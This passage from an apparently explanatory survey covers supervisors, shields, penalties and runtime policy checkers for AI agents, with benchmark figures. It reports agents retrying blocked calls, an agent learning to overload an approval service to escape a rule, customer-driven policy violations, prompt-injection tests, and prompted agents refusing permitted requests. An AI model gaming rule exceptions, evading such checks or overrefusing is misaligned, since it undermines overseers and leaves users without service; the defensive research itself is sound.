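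But a wrong estimate can greatly increase the number of calls the agent needs. In an example from Gu and Zhu, the true values are `a = 0.99` and `b = 0.01`, but the designer estimates them as 0.5 and 0.99. The rule then blocks `enter`, and the agent needs 100 calls on average instead of 2. This loss, too, grows without limit as `a` approaches 1. An agent that never proposed `direct` would never finish, even though the supervisor allows that route.

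The permissive supervisor doesn't need such an estimate, so it stays valid if someone replaces the language model or rewrites its instructions. Either change could affect how the agent tends to behave and make an estimate out of date.

An agent's habits after a refusal are also hard to estimate from records of it running unsupervised. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes two systems that behave identically without a guard, and in which the guard's judgements are equally accurate. After a refusal at the first step, one system stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. No amount of data from unsupervised runs can distinguish them, so a designer has to observe the agent under supervision.

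### Agents that respond to a refusal

The ratio is unlimited only if a refusal does not change the agent's habits. If the agent instead never repeats a proposal that was refused in the same state, it needs `1 + a(1 + b)` calls under the permissive supervisor and `1 + a` under the strict one. For `a = 0.5` and `b = 0.9`, that is 1.95 and 1.5 calls. The ratio is below 1.5 for any `a` and `b`, and the permissive supervisor now causes fewer refusals, on average 0.45 instead of 0.5 in this example. This simple kind of learning therefore removes most of the reason to close the room.

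Real agents vary in how often they retry a blocked action. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested five Qwen language models on customer-service tasks with a checker that blocked tool calls that violated the policy. When the checker said only that a call had not run, the agents made 983 blocked calls for 620 distinct denied actions, or about 1.6 attempts per action. Qwen3.5-2B averaged 1.9. If it was equally likely to retry after every refusal, that probability was about 0.48, well below the 0.9 in the example.

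An average can hide agents that get stuck in a loop. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) reports that language-model agents frequently repeat the same incorrect action. It placed agents in situations where they had already repeated such an action three or six times. Some kept repeating it without noticing, while others noticed and tried something else.

An agent may also learn over many runs. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn from rewards while a filter replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. It proves that if the filter intervenes only when necessary, an agent that learns to do as well as possible under it earns as much reward as the best safe strategy. A stricter filter might rule that strategy out. The result assumes that the filter is perfect, that the environment's rules do not change, and that interventions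 carry no penalty of their own. The paper also cites earlier studies in which controllers that did not account for a filter kept triggering it.

In the room example, an agent that learned to minimise its calls would always propose `direct`, so blocking `enter` would make no difference. The strict supervisor helps only an agent that has not learned this.

### Telling the agent what is allowed

Gu and Zhu also assume that the supervisor does not tell the agent which actions it allows. If it did, and the agent proposed only those actions, neither supervisor would have to refuse anything. For `a = 0.5`, the average would still be 1.5 calls under the permissive supervisor and one under the strict supervisor, but only because the route through the room is longer.

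Some systems tell the agent what the policy is or why a call was refused. *Sapien* (2026) describes a policy engine that adds the current policy to the agent's context and reports which condition a refused call failed. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the example of a refusal message with an instruction not to send email to external addresses, so that the agent can stop or find another way instead of retrying.

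Explanations also helped in the tests by Sankar and colleagues. When the checker named the broken rule and gave a hint, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. Agents later met the missing requirement and carried out 9.1% of denied actions, up from 5.5%. An explanation can therefore prevent some blocked calls without restricting the agent further.

There are also reasons to keep the list of allowed actions secret from the agent. An attacker's hidden instruction can make the agent try a protected action, infer something from the refusal, and leak it through a permitted call. The list would reveal this information immediately. An agent under an attacker's control might also ignore the list and keep proposing forbidden actions.

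### Options, cost and what the agent can still achieve

How much a supervisor takes away from an agent depends on the measure. For the room example with `a = 0.5` and `b = 0.9`, the measures give different answers:

| Measure | Permissive | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Complete runs allowed | 2 | 1 |
| Blocked actions, added up over all states | 1 | 2 |
| Most blocked actions along one run | 1 | 1 |
| Average number of refusals | 4.5 | 1 |
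| Average number of calls | 6 | 2 |
| Calls needed by the best possible agent | 1 | 1 |

The two counts of blocked actions follow *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015), which assigns each blocked action a penalty that can be higher for more important options. The static penalty adds these up over all states, including those the agent cannot reach. The dynamic penalty counts only those the agent encounters, taking the worst case over its permitted choices. The supervisors tie on the dynamic penalty because under each supervisor the agent encounters one blocked action, either at the start or in the room. In this approach the agent picks only from the allowed actions, so retries do not count.

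Penalties for forbidding options let us compare supervisors when neither allows everything the other does, but someone has to decide how much each option matters. *Multi-weighted Reachability Games and Their Application to Permissiveness* (2023) measures these penalties separately from the cost of reaching the goal. In its example, the smallest penalty that still guarantees reaching the goal is 2, and the lowest cost that can be guaranteed with that penalty is 16.

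Cost matters to whoever pays for the calls, but it is a poor measure of autonomy, because an agent also costs little if it gives up after its first refusal or has stopped proposing anything the supervisor might refuse. The result also depends on how the designer values different endings. In Gu and Zhu's release example, aborting a rollout initially counts as no worse than completing it. If an abort counts as worse than about 6.3 refusals, the least intrusive supervisor blocks the abort and makes the agent wait for the freeze to end.

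Supervisors can also be compared by what the best possible agent could still achieve under them. By this measure, a more permissive supervisor is never worse, because every strategy available under a stricter one remains available. But actual agents may fall well short of what is possible. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents under security restrictions that the agents discovered only when an action failed. At least 82 of the 89 tasks remained solvable under the strictest policy. Yet the agents' success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop, but its cost per task rose by 167%. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell by 18 points, while its cost rose by only 16%. Some agents retried blocked actions, some found another route and some gave up.

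Autonomy, as Banihashemi and colleagues use the word, is best measured by the agent's options, since these do not depend on whether the agent uses them well. Blocking `enter` saves calls but reduces autonomy. A designer who wants to save calls can start with the permissive supervisor, explain refusals where secrecy is unnecessary, and apply the threshold rule only where the agent keeps getting stuck. If the agent's habits later improve, the designer can remove the extra restrictions without affecting safety.

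## Restriction compared with reward and training

A supervisor works on any agent whose actions it can block, because it changes the agent's options rather than its preferences. Designers can also try to change what the agent chooses, by penalising violations or by training the agent until it avoids them.

Suppose a delivery robot's shortest route crosses a school yard that it should keep out of. A constraint removes the route through the yard. A penalty leaves that route open but gives a robot that weighs rewards less reason to take it. Training changes the robot itself, for example by having it imitate robots that go round the yard, so that it later avoids the yard without a block or a penalty.

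Reward and training often occur together. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its policy, which is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A penalty therefore affects the agent's behaviour only through training. But a planner that recalculates its route before every trip responds to a new penalty immediately, without training.

| | Constraint | Reward | Training |
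|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The actions the agent can take | Which available action it prefers | The agent that does the choosing |
| What it guarantees | Every run meets the specification, if the model is right | The best policy has the highest average reward | Nothing in itself, but tests can estimate how often violations occur |
| What designers must know in advance | Which actions may lead to a violation, and which they can block | How bad a violation is compared with the task, and how to detect one | Good examples, or a way to judge behaviour |
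| What remains after removal | Nothing, since all options return | Only what the agent has learned from it | The learned behaviour, until further training changes it |

Designers who use penalties need to detect violations but don't need to predict them. But an agent that learns from penalties has to commit some violations first, so designers usually train it in a simulator.

### A shortcut worth 10

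Suppose a shortcut is worth 10 more to an agent than the long way round, but leads to a violation with probability 0.05. If a violation costs a penalty `P`, the average gain from the shortcut is

`10 − 0.05 × P`

This is positive for any penalty below 200. At a penalty of 199, an agent that maximises its average reward takes the shortcut every time. After 100 trips, the probability of at least one violation is over 99%.

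Suppose a supervisor can block the shortcut but not the violation that may follow it. The violation is then an uncontrollable action, so the supervisor blocks the shortcut. It would do the same if the probability of the violation were one in a million, because the theory distinguishes only between possible and impossible events.

| Probability of a violation | Penalty above which the agent avoids the shortcut | Supervisor |
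|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 200 | blocks it |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | blocks it |
| 0.000001 | 10,000,000 | blocks it |
| 0 | none | allows it |

An agent facing a penalty will still violate the specification if the gain is large enough. If the probability of incurring the penalty is 0.05, the agent will take a shortcut worth 20 at any penalty below 400. The agent also acts on its own estimate of that probability, so if it estimates 0.02, it will take a shortcut worth 10 at any penalty below 500.

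The supervisor has the opposite fault. It would give up a gain of a million to avoid a negligible risk, and if every action carries some risk, it blocks them all. Modellers usually avoid this by leaving very unlikely events out of the model, which sets an unstated threshold for acceptable risk. The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues makes the threshold explicit by keeping the probability of a violation below a chosen limit.

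### How large a penalty has to be

A finite penalty can be enough if an unsafe action is certain to cause a violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) compares the best result of an unsafe action with the worst result of a safe one. Suppose each step of the task earns between `r_min` and `r_max`, and the agent discounts rewards by a factor `γ` per step. An unsafe action leads to a violation within `H` steps, after which the agent receives `−C` at every step for ever. At best, the unsafe action earns `r_max` for `H` steps before the penalties begin. The safe action earns at least `r_min` for ever. The safe action is therefore always better if

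`C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max`

A more distant violation needs a larger penalty because discounting reduces the penalty's effect on the agent's choice. With rewards between 0 and 1 and `γ = 0.9`, the penalty per step must exceed about 1.9 if the violation follows within 10 steps, and about 193 if it may take up to 50 steps.

*ROSARL* (2023) looks for the exact penalty at which the best policies minimise the probability of reaching an unsafe state, whatever the task's rewards. Too small a penalty leaves unsafe behaviour in place, and too large a penalty slows learning. The paper gives an algorithm that lets the agent learn this penalty while it learns the task. Even with the right penalty, the agent only minimises the risk, so it still takes the least dangerous route when every route is dangerous.

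### Restraining bolts

In the *Star Wars* films, a restraining bolt is a device that keeps a droid obedient. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, developed a version for reinforcement learning. It starts from a rule in LTLf or its extension LDLf, which a computer translates into an automaton, as it would for a supervisor. But the bolt doesn't block anything. It observes the run, updates the automaton after each step and pays the agent an extra reward when the automaton accepts:

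`total reward = task reward + rewards for all rules whose automata accept`

The bolt also gives the agent the current state of each automaton, which the agent needs in order to act differently at different stages. In one of the paper's examples, a robot at a party must serve every guest exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors. The automaton's state records which guests have been served, because the robot itself has no memory of this.

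The agent and the bolt can observe different facts. The party robot sees where the drinks, snacks and guests are, while the bolt also has access to the guests' identities and ages. De Giacomo and colleagues state that the agent can learn the best policy with ordinary methods, using only its own observations and the automaton states. But their proof assumes that the bolt's hidden facts add no information about what will happen next. In the experiment, the guests sat in fixed places, so the robot could learn which seat not to serve alcohol to. The assumption would fail if the guests swapped seats at every party, because the robot could not tell in advance who was a minor.

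The paper reports these experiments, among others:

| Task | Rule | Agent | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video game Breakout, 4 × 6 bricks | Clear the columns from left to right | Moves and fires | 5 minutes |
| Breakout, 4 × 5 bricks | Same | Only moves | 1 hour |
| Grid with seven colours | Visit two cells of each colour, in a fixed order of colours | Moves in four directions | 3 minutes |
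| Same grid | Visit all three cells of each colour, in order | Drives and turns | 1 hour |
| Party with two guests | One drink and one snack each, no alcohol for minors | Service robot | 3 minutes |

The agents learned to follow the rules in all five cases, and the party robot did so after about one minute. The same bolt worked for both Breakout agents, although they had to learn different policies. But the researchers chose the time limits so that training would always find a policy that followed the rule, so the experiments show that the method can work but don't measure how often it fails when training time is short.

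De Giacomo and colleagues' method does not guarantee compliance during or after training. If a rule demands something the agent cannot do, the agent comes only as close to complying as the rewards make worthwhile. To prove that a trained agent complies, a designer would have to model how its actions affect the facts in the rule. A supervisor that looks ahead needs much the same model from the start.

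### Rewarding compliance or punishing violations

Rewarding compliance can encourage an agent to idle instead of finishing its task. For example, an agent that must apologise when a customer complains is compliant as long as nobody complains. If the bolt gives a reward of 1 for each compliant step and finishing the task is worth 10, the agent gets more reward by idling for eleven steps than by finishing at once.

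*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) therefore reverses the method. Its formula describes the violation, here `F(complaint ∧ ¬apology)`, and the agent receives a penalty when the automaton accepts. The agent then gets no reward for idling. The automaton resets after a violation so that the next one also brings a penalty.

Separate penalties also suit duties that arise from a violation, such as the earlier duty to make a forbidden fence white. Suppose any fence incurs a penalty of 5, and a fence that isn't white incurs 5 more. The total penalty is then 0 for no fence, 5 for a white fence and 10 for a green one, which ranks them in the intended order.

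### Shields

A shield applies supervision to a learning agent. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield by treating a safety specification and a simplified model of the environment as a game between the agent and the environment. As in the finite-state computation for supervisors, the shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead to a state from which the agent can avoid violating the specification forever.

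Their example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never run dry or fill up completely. An open valve lets in one or two litres per second, up to one litre per second flows out, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield does not let the agent open the valve above 93 litres, because from 94 litres, three seconds of inflow could fill the tank before the agent is allowed to close the valve again.

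A shield placed before the agent provides a list of safe actions, like the supervisors in earlier sections. It can instead be placed after the agent, where it replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. The agent can also submit a ranking of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. Replacing a choice goes further than ordinary supervision because the agent may perform an action it did not propose.

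Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the shield interferes as little as possible given its model. It blocks an action only if, in at least one environment that fits the model, the action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove. The size of this risk does not affect the shield's decision, so it treats the shortcut from the calculation as a supervisor would. A crude model can also make it block actions that are safe in the real environment.

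If the environment does something that the model rules out, the shield stops restricting the agent because the guarantee no longer applies, whereas Gu and Zhu's supervisor stops admitting actions.

The shield was tested on four kinds of task:

- In a small grid with bombs, only unshielded agents received negative rewards. One of them faced large penalties for unsafe actions and never reached the highest score, which an unshielded agent with ordinary penalties did reach.
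- In a driving simulation, the unshielded car still crashed at the end of training. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster.
- In the video game Seaquest, the shield prevented all violations without changing the agent's score.
- In the water tank, agents with and without a shield found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

These results depend on a model that was good enough, which Alshiekh and colleagues name as the method's main drawback.

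The shield must stay in place after training. When it replaces an unsafe action, the designer can either punish the agent for proposing that action or give the agent the reward that the safe action earned. Punishment discourages unsafe proposals but does not rule them out. Giving the agent the safe action's reward gives it no incentive to stop proposing unsafe actions, because the shield replaces them with safe ones. An agent that never violates the specification under a shield may therefore violate it as soon as someone removes the shield.

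Punishing an agent for corrected choices can also harm its performance. In a larger grid with a moving opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and was not punished for corrected choices found the best path.

### When the best policy survives the restriction

A restriction during training may keep an agent from trying the best actions. According to Chen, a supervised agent can still learn the value of every action, as it would without a supervisor, when the specification "covers" the environment. This means that for each non-goal state and each action, some permitted history leads to the state and lets the agent take the action there.

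The earlier rule against moving right twice in a row meets this condition on the four-by-four grid. An agent that starts in the top left corner and moves right may not move right again from the next cell. But it can also reach that cell by moving down, right and up, and then it may move right. The agent can therefore try every action in every cell, although not on every visit.

A stricter rule allows a move to the right only immediately after a move down. No move down ends in the top row, so the agent can never try moving right in that row, and the specification does not cover the grid.

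An agent doesn't need to cover the environment to find one good route. If the goal is in the bottom right corner, the shortest routes take six moves, and one of them alternates between down and right, which even the stricter rule allows. The agent can therefore find a shortest route without learning the value of every action.

The condition also doesn't ensure that the learned policy obeys the rule. Chen's agent learns the policy that would be best without restrictions, which could include three moves to the right in a row, even though the first rule forbids this. The supervisor still has to block such moves when the agent follows this policy. Checking the condition requires a known environment without chance events, and Chen assumes that the supervisor can block every action.

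### The normative supervisor as filter and teacher

Neufeld and three colleagues introduced the normative supervisor in 2021 as a filter for agents subject to legal or ethical norms. At each step, the supervisor translates the current state and the norms into a logic that handles exceptions. A theorem prover then determines which actions the norms prohibit, and the supervisor removes them. If no action complies, it allows only those that violate the norms least.

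This filter checks only the next action. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a car that may not enter private property. The filter stops the car at the boundary, so the car has to turn back, even though it could have taken a permitted route from the start.

Neufeld therefore used the same theorem prover to train the agent. It checks each action that the agent takes in training, and the agent receives a punishment if the norms prohibit the action. The test was a small Pac-Man game in which the player must be "benevolent". The norms define eating a blue ghost as eating a person, and eating a person as not benevolent. Eating the ghost would earn 200 points. The agents trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games:

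| Training | Filter during the test | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without punishments | no | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| With punishments | no | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Without punishments | yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| With punishments | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The filter alone prevented all violations but made the agent play badly. The shielded agents in Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments avoided this problem, probably because they learned with the shield switched on. Neufeld's agent had learned to play without a filter and had one only during the test. Punishments alone reduced violations to a sixth. Combining the filter with punishments gave the best results. The agent ate only one ghost in 1,000 games, when the two collided just as the ghost became edible.

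The results were less clear in a larger maze with two ghosts, where the agent could get trapped as in the earlier Pac-Man example. Over 1,000 games, the agent ate about 34 ghosts after training with punishments, 43 with the filter alone and 21 with both. Neufeld concludes that training worked better than the filter because the agent learned to avoid some of the traps. This explanation is plausible, but the difference of nine ghosts could be due to chance.

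### Why the size of the punishment did not matter

Neufeld proved that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies count as ethical. This seems to contradict the calculation with the shortcut, where the outcome depended on whether the penalty exceeded 200.

Neufeld instead totals the task reward and the punishments separately. A policy is ethical if no other policy incurs less total punishment. Doubling the punishment doubles every policy's punishment total, so their order stays the same. The agent should then choose the ethical policy with the highest total task reward.

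The shortcut has an average punishment of `0.05 × P`, and the long way has an average of zero. The long way is better for any positive `P`, even 0.01. The gain of 10 would matter only if both routes had the same average punishment.

One of Neufeld's two methods applies this ranking directly. The other adds the accounts together after multiplying the punishments by a weight `w`. The shortcut then pays if

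`10 − w × 0.05 × P > 0`

which is true whenever `w × P` is below 200. With a punishment of 1, the weight must exceed 200, and with a punishment of 100, it must exceed 2. The size of the punishment is irrelevant only if the designer adjusts the weight to match. Neufeld relies on an earlier proof that a suitable weight exists if there is an ethical policy.

A strict ranking has the same fault as the supervisor, because no gain can justify any additional risk. In the larger maze, the agent with the strict ranking stayed at its starting point, where it could not eat a ghost. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) describes a self-driving car whose highest priority is to avoid collisions. If a collision is impossible in the garage, the car never leaves it. Unlike a supervisor, a strict ranking still determines what the agent should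 do when every option carries some risk, because the agent can take the least risky one.

### Calculating penalties for ranked rules

*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) shows how to calculate penalties that enforce a ranking of rules. The method first finds every policy that would be best under some combination of penalties. It then looks for the smallest penalties under which the best policy is the one with the right priorities.

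They tested this on a simulated merchant who gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market. The merchant must first reach the market before sunset and second avoid dangerous areas, but every route to the market crosses at least one dangerous area. The method set the penalties at 15.5 for arriving late and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The more important rule has the smaller penalty, presumably because the merchant already earns money by reaching the market. With these penalties, the merchant crossed one dangerous area to arrive on time and avoided a second, although the route through it offered more resources. With only the rule against danger, the merchant circled near home until time ran out.

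The paper proves that any policy that is optimal under these penalties respects the ranking. This guarantee is weaker than a supervisor's because the agent may not have found an optimal policy when training ends, and because an optimal policy minimises a discounted count of violations, in which later ones matter less. With a discount factor of 0.9, two violations after ten steps count as about 0.7 of one violation now.

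Calculating the penalties for the merchant's two rules took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory. The calculation also uses a model of the environment, so penalties lose part of their advantage over supervision. But the agent learns a separate value for each rule, so a designer can suspend a rule without retraining the agent. In one test, the merchant was forbidden to cut wood for the first 15 steps and was then allowed to collect some. It left the first tree alone and cut the second.

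### Rare violations after long training

In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues stopped calculating the penalties for larger environments and searched for them by trial and error. They also relaxed the ranking, so that doing much better on a less important rule can outweigh doing slightly worse on a more important one. They trained neural networks to play Pac-Man with two standard learning algorithms, DQN and PPO. For the rule against eating ghosts, they tried penalties from 50 to 5,000 and chose 1,637, about eight times what a ghost is worth. Higher penalties reduced both violations and scores until both levelled off.

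| Rule | Algorithm | Ghosts eaten per game | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 3.71 | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 3.64 | 1,498 |
| Eat no ghosts | DQN | 0.0089 | 869 |
| Eat no ghosts | PPO | 0.0048 | 839 |

Each ghost earns 200 points, so eating 3.7 fewer ghosts would lower a score by about 740 points. The scores fell by less than that, so the drop doesn't mean that the agents played worse. Violations became very rare, but at the lower rate an agent still eats about 48 ghosts in 10,000 games. That may be acceptable for a rule about courtesy, but not for one against releasing software during a freeze.

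The result also depends on the learning algorithm. In another test, a more important rule required the agent to eat a ghost early in the game, which conflicted with the ban. With the same penalties, PPO broke the more important rule in about 4% of games and DQN in 41%. DQN won 18% of its games, compared with 82% for PPO. A supervisor's guarantee does not depend on how the agent learned, although the agent's performance at the task still does.

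### Agents that avoid the rule

An agent that learns from penalties may also find a way to escape a rule without breaking it. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way its designers did not intend. Suppose an agent is allowed to issue refunds without approval only while the approval service is down. If refunds earn it a reward, it may learn to overload the service. It then receives no penalty for issuing refunds without approval, because the exception applies.

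Restriction does not solve this problem by itself. A supervisor allows every run that satisfies the formal rule, including one in which the agent overloads the service first, and an agent that learns under supervision can learn to do this. Under either method, the designer has to fix the rule, for example by stating that an outage caused by the agent does not lift the ban. The supervisor can then block the refund if it can tell whether the agent caused the outage.

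## Experiments with language-model agents

A language model acts by writing text that names a tool and its arguments, such as `refund(18)`. The surrounding software must read this text and run the tool, so a supervisor can refuse the call before the tool runs. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) built such a checkpoint, AgentSpec, into LangChain, a widely used framework for agents. AgentSpec can intervene before each action, after each result and when the agent finishes its task.

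### One refund rule in four systems

Suppose a customer-service agent may refund an order only after a manager has approved a refund for that order. The agent requests approval with the tool `getApproval`, which returns "granted" or "denied". The manager has approved a refund for order 17, and the agent now proposes to refund order 18.

An AgentSpec rule consists of a trigger, a condition and a response:

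`rule @refund trigger refund check !approved_for_order enforce user_inspection end`

When the agent proposes a refund, AgentSpec runs the function `approved_for_order`, which someone has to program. The function receives the run so far and searches it for an approval of order 18. It finds none, so AgentSpec asks the user whether to go ahead. The rule could instead stop the agent, run a fixed action or prompt the language model to reconsider.

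Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, developed Agent-C, which intervenes while the model is still generating its next step. In its language, the rule is

`before(refund(order=o1), True, f:getApproval(order=o2), o1 == o2 && output(f) == "granted")`

Agent-C translates the rule, the history and the proposed call into logical formulas. A solver then determines whether any continuation of the run could satisfy the rule. For example, if the call needed prior approval and didn't get it, no continuation can satisfy the rule. If the model's weights are open, Agent-C then deletes the call and lets the model write another from that point. Providers of closed models don't expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt. If several attempts fail, the model receives an error message.

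VIGIL, the system by Li and colleagues, also uses a solver. It first converts the agent's commands into events with named arguments, so that a rule doesn't depend on how the agent phrased a command. The refund rule then becomes

`prec(action = refund ∧ order = x, action = getApproval ∧ order = x ∧ output ~ "granted")`

Because the refund and the approval share the variable `x`, they must concern the same order. VIGIL checks the whole history together with the pending call, denies the call and reports it as the step that broke the rule. A language model drafts such rules from the written instructions but has no part in deciding whether a call breaks them.

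ContrAgent uses the temporal contracts described earlier. The formula for "no refund before approval" would allow a refund for one order after the approval of another, so the contract must also compare the order number in the call with a stored number, such as that of the last approved order. If only that number is stored, an agent that gets approval for order 17 and then order 18 can refund only order 18. ContrAgent blocks a call that would permanently violate the contract, removes the call from the record and can tell the agent which step is missing.

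### Prompting compared with enforcement

Writing the rules into the agent's prompt is much easier than enforcing them. Xiao and colleagues compared the two approaches on SOPBench, which tests whether agents follow operating procedures. They used 40 tasks from each of seven fields: banking, driver and vehicle licensing, healthcare, hotels, libraries, universities and online shopping. The procedure permits the customer's request in some tasks and forbids it in others. Success is the share of permitted tasks the agent completes, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks in which the request is blocked. The agent ran on Google's gemini-2.5-flash.

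| Method | Success | Safety | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervision | 91% | 32% | none |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The unsupervised agent was not given the rules, which partly explains its low safety score. Putting the rules in the prompt prevented most violations but also made the agent refuse many permitted requests. Its success rate on the hotel tasks fell from 100% to 30%, whereas under contracts it stayed at 100%.

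The gap widened as the procedures became longer. The prompted agent completed 87% of permitted tasks with one or two constraints, but only 18% with ten or more. Under contracts, success was at least 77% and safety at least 92% at every length. The second model blocked even more permitted requests than the prompted agent did, and only 6% of permitted tasks succeeded with ten or more constraints.

Contracts lowered success in only one field, healthcare, from 90% to 83%. There, the agent did not try again after a refusal, although it could have. All the lost safety points came from the university tasks. Xiao and colleagues attribute these losses to the benchmark's scoring, which could not distinguish a permitted change from a forbidden one.

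In the same test with a weaker model, gemini-2.5-flash-lite, safety with the rules in the prompt fell from 94% to 45%, while safety under contracts stayed at 98%. The contracts' verdicts on calls did not depend on which model proposed them. But success under contracts fell from 90% to 68%, because a supervisor cannot make a weak agent better at its permitted tasks.

The comparison treats prompting and contracts as alternatives, although a designer can use both. Stating the rules in the prompt may lead the agent to propose fewer forbidden calls, but it may also bring back the unnecessary refusals.

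### What the contracts missed

Xiao and colleagues also applied the SOPBench contracts to recorded runs by 23 models. The contracts wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the safe runs for 19 of the models. But they found only about 75% of the 5,435 unsafe runs, and only 55% of those by gemini-2.5-flash, the model in the main test.

The contracts missed unsafe runs mostly because they lacked the necessary rules, rather than because events were misread. Giving them perfect information on whether the agent's main action had succeeded raised the share of unsafe runs they detected by only 0.3 percentage points. The live test covered 280 tasks, so its 98% safety score may overstate how complete the contracts were.

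In another test, they replayed recorded runs with prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. The contracts blocked calls with outside effects if the target, such as a recipient, came from this material rather than from the user and the task did not require it. Across 22 models, the share of successful attacks fell from 18.0% to 5.3%, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%.

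Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82% involved no harmful tool call. For example, some only distracted the agent from its task or changed its reply. The rest led to calls in which every argument was a legitimate value. The result also depends on a list of legitimate targets, which the researchers took partly from the benchmark's reference solutions. A deployed agent would not have such a list. Contracts learned from the recorded attacks reduced the success rate further, to 1.7%, but the researchers tested them on the same attacks, so this figure is weak evidence of how well they would stop new ones.

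Some violations may not be worth preventing. Xiao and colleagues used contracts to grade finished customer-service runs on another benchmark, τ²-bench. Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of the tasks in all four attempts, depending on the field, but it broke a rule in at least one attempt at every such task. This was mostly due to a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which at least 97% of Claude's successful runs broke. When this rule was excluded, Claude completed 59%, 26% and 19% of the tasks in the three fields in all four attempts without a violation. A supervisor that enforced the rule would have intervened in almost every run, probably with little benefit to customers.

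### Agent-C and perfect conformance

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, in which a language model plays the customer. They used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, plus 17 more of each kind in which the customer tries to make the agent break the policy. Conformance is the share of runs that follow the policy. Utility is the share in which the agent follows the policy and completes the task. The table covers the ordinary tasks.

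| Model and field | Conformance alone | Conformance with Agent-C | Utility alone | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
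| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

Agent-C's design should produce perfect conformance, because Kamath and colleagues encoded the benchmark's own policy and proved that Agent-C never accepts a call that would make the encoded rules impossible to satisfy. The figure shows that the implementation works, but not whether the rules were the right ones.

Utility is more informative than conformance because it counts only runs that complete the task while following the policy. Preventing a violation therefore raises utility only if the agent then finds a permitted way to complete the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely did so in the airline tasks, where conformance rose by 30 points and utility by only 1.5. Qwen3-32B benefited far more, and its utility roughly doubled in both fields.

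Even strong models sometimes broke a policy stated in their prompt when customers tried to get them to. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 5 of the 17 retail tasks. In one, a customer who had paid by credit card wanted the refund sent to a PayPal account. The prompt required refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card, but Claude still tried to send the money to PayPal. Agent-C can check facts that don't appear in the run, so it looked up how the customer had paid and rejected the call, and the agent then passed the case to a human. With Agent-C, no model carried out a harmful request in any of these tasks.

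Kamath and colleagues also compared two ways of handling a rejected call with Qwen3-8B, either letting the model rewrite the call starting from the tool's name or sending it the whole prompt again. In the retail tasks, rewriting reduced the output from about 600 to 359 tokens (pieces of text) per step and raised utility from 36.5% to 42.1%, without changing what the supervisor allows. Agent-C still slowed the agent down. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 seconds without supervision.

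### Rules that span several steps

Li and colleagues built a test from 152 recorded runs, 72 of which violated the instructions for the skills involved. Many of these violations depend on the order of several steps, or on whether two steps concern the same file. The researchers gave the same rules to VIGIL, AgentSpec, Progent (which checks each call against a list of permissions), and a language model acting as judge.

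| System | Violations found, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Model as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL's advantage almost disappeared on 629 recorded prompt-injection runs, where a single call usually reveals the violation. All four systems found at least 95% of the violations in these runs.

VIGIL also needs the values of each call's arguments. When Li and colleagues removed these, the share of violations it found fell from 96% to 64%. In the refund example, VIGIL could then detect that an approval came before the refund, but not that the two concerned different orders.

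VIGIL took 4.4 seconds per run on average. The language model took 4.1 seconds to turn the instructions into rules, and checking the rules took 0.3 seconds. A deployed system could store and reuse the rules.

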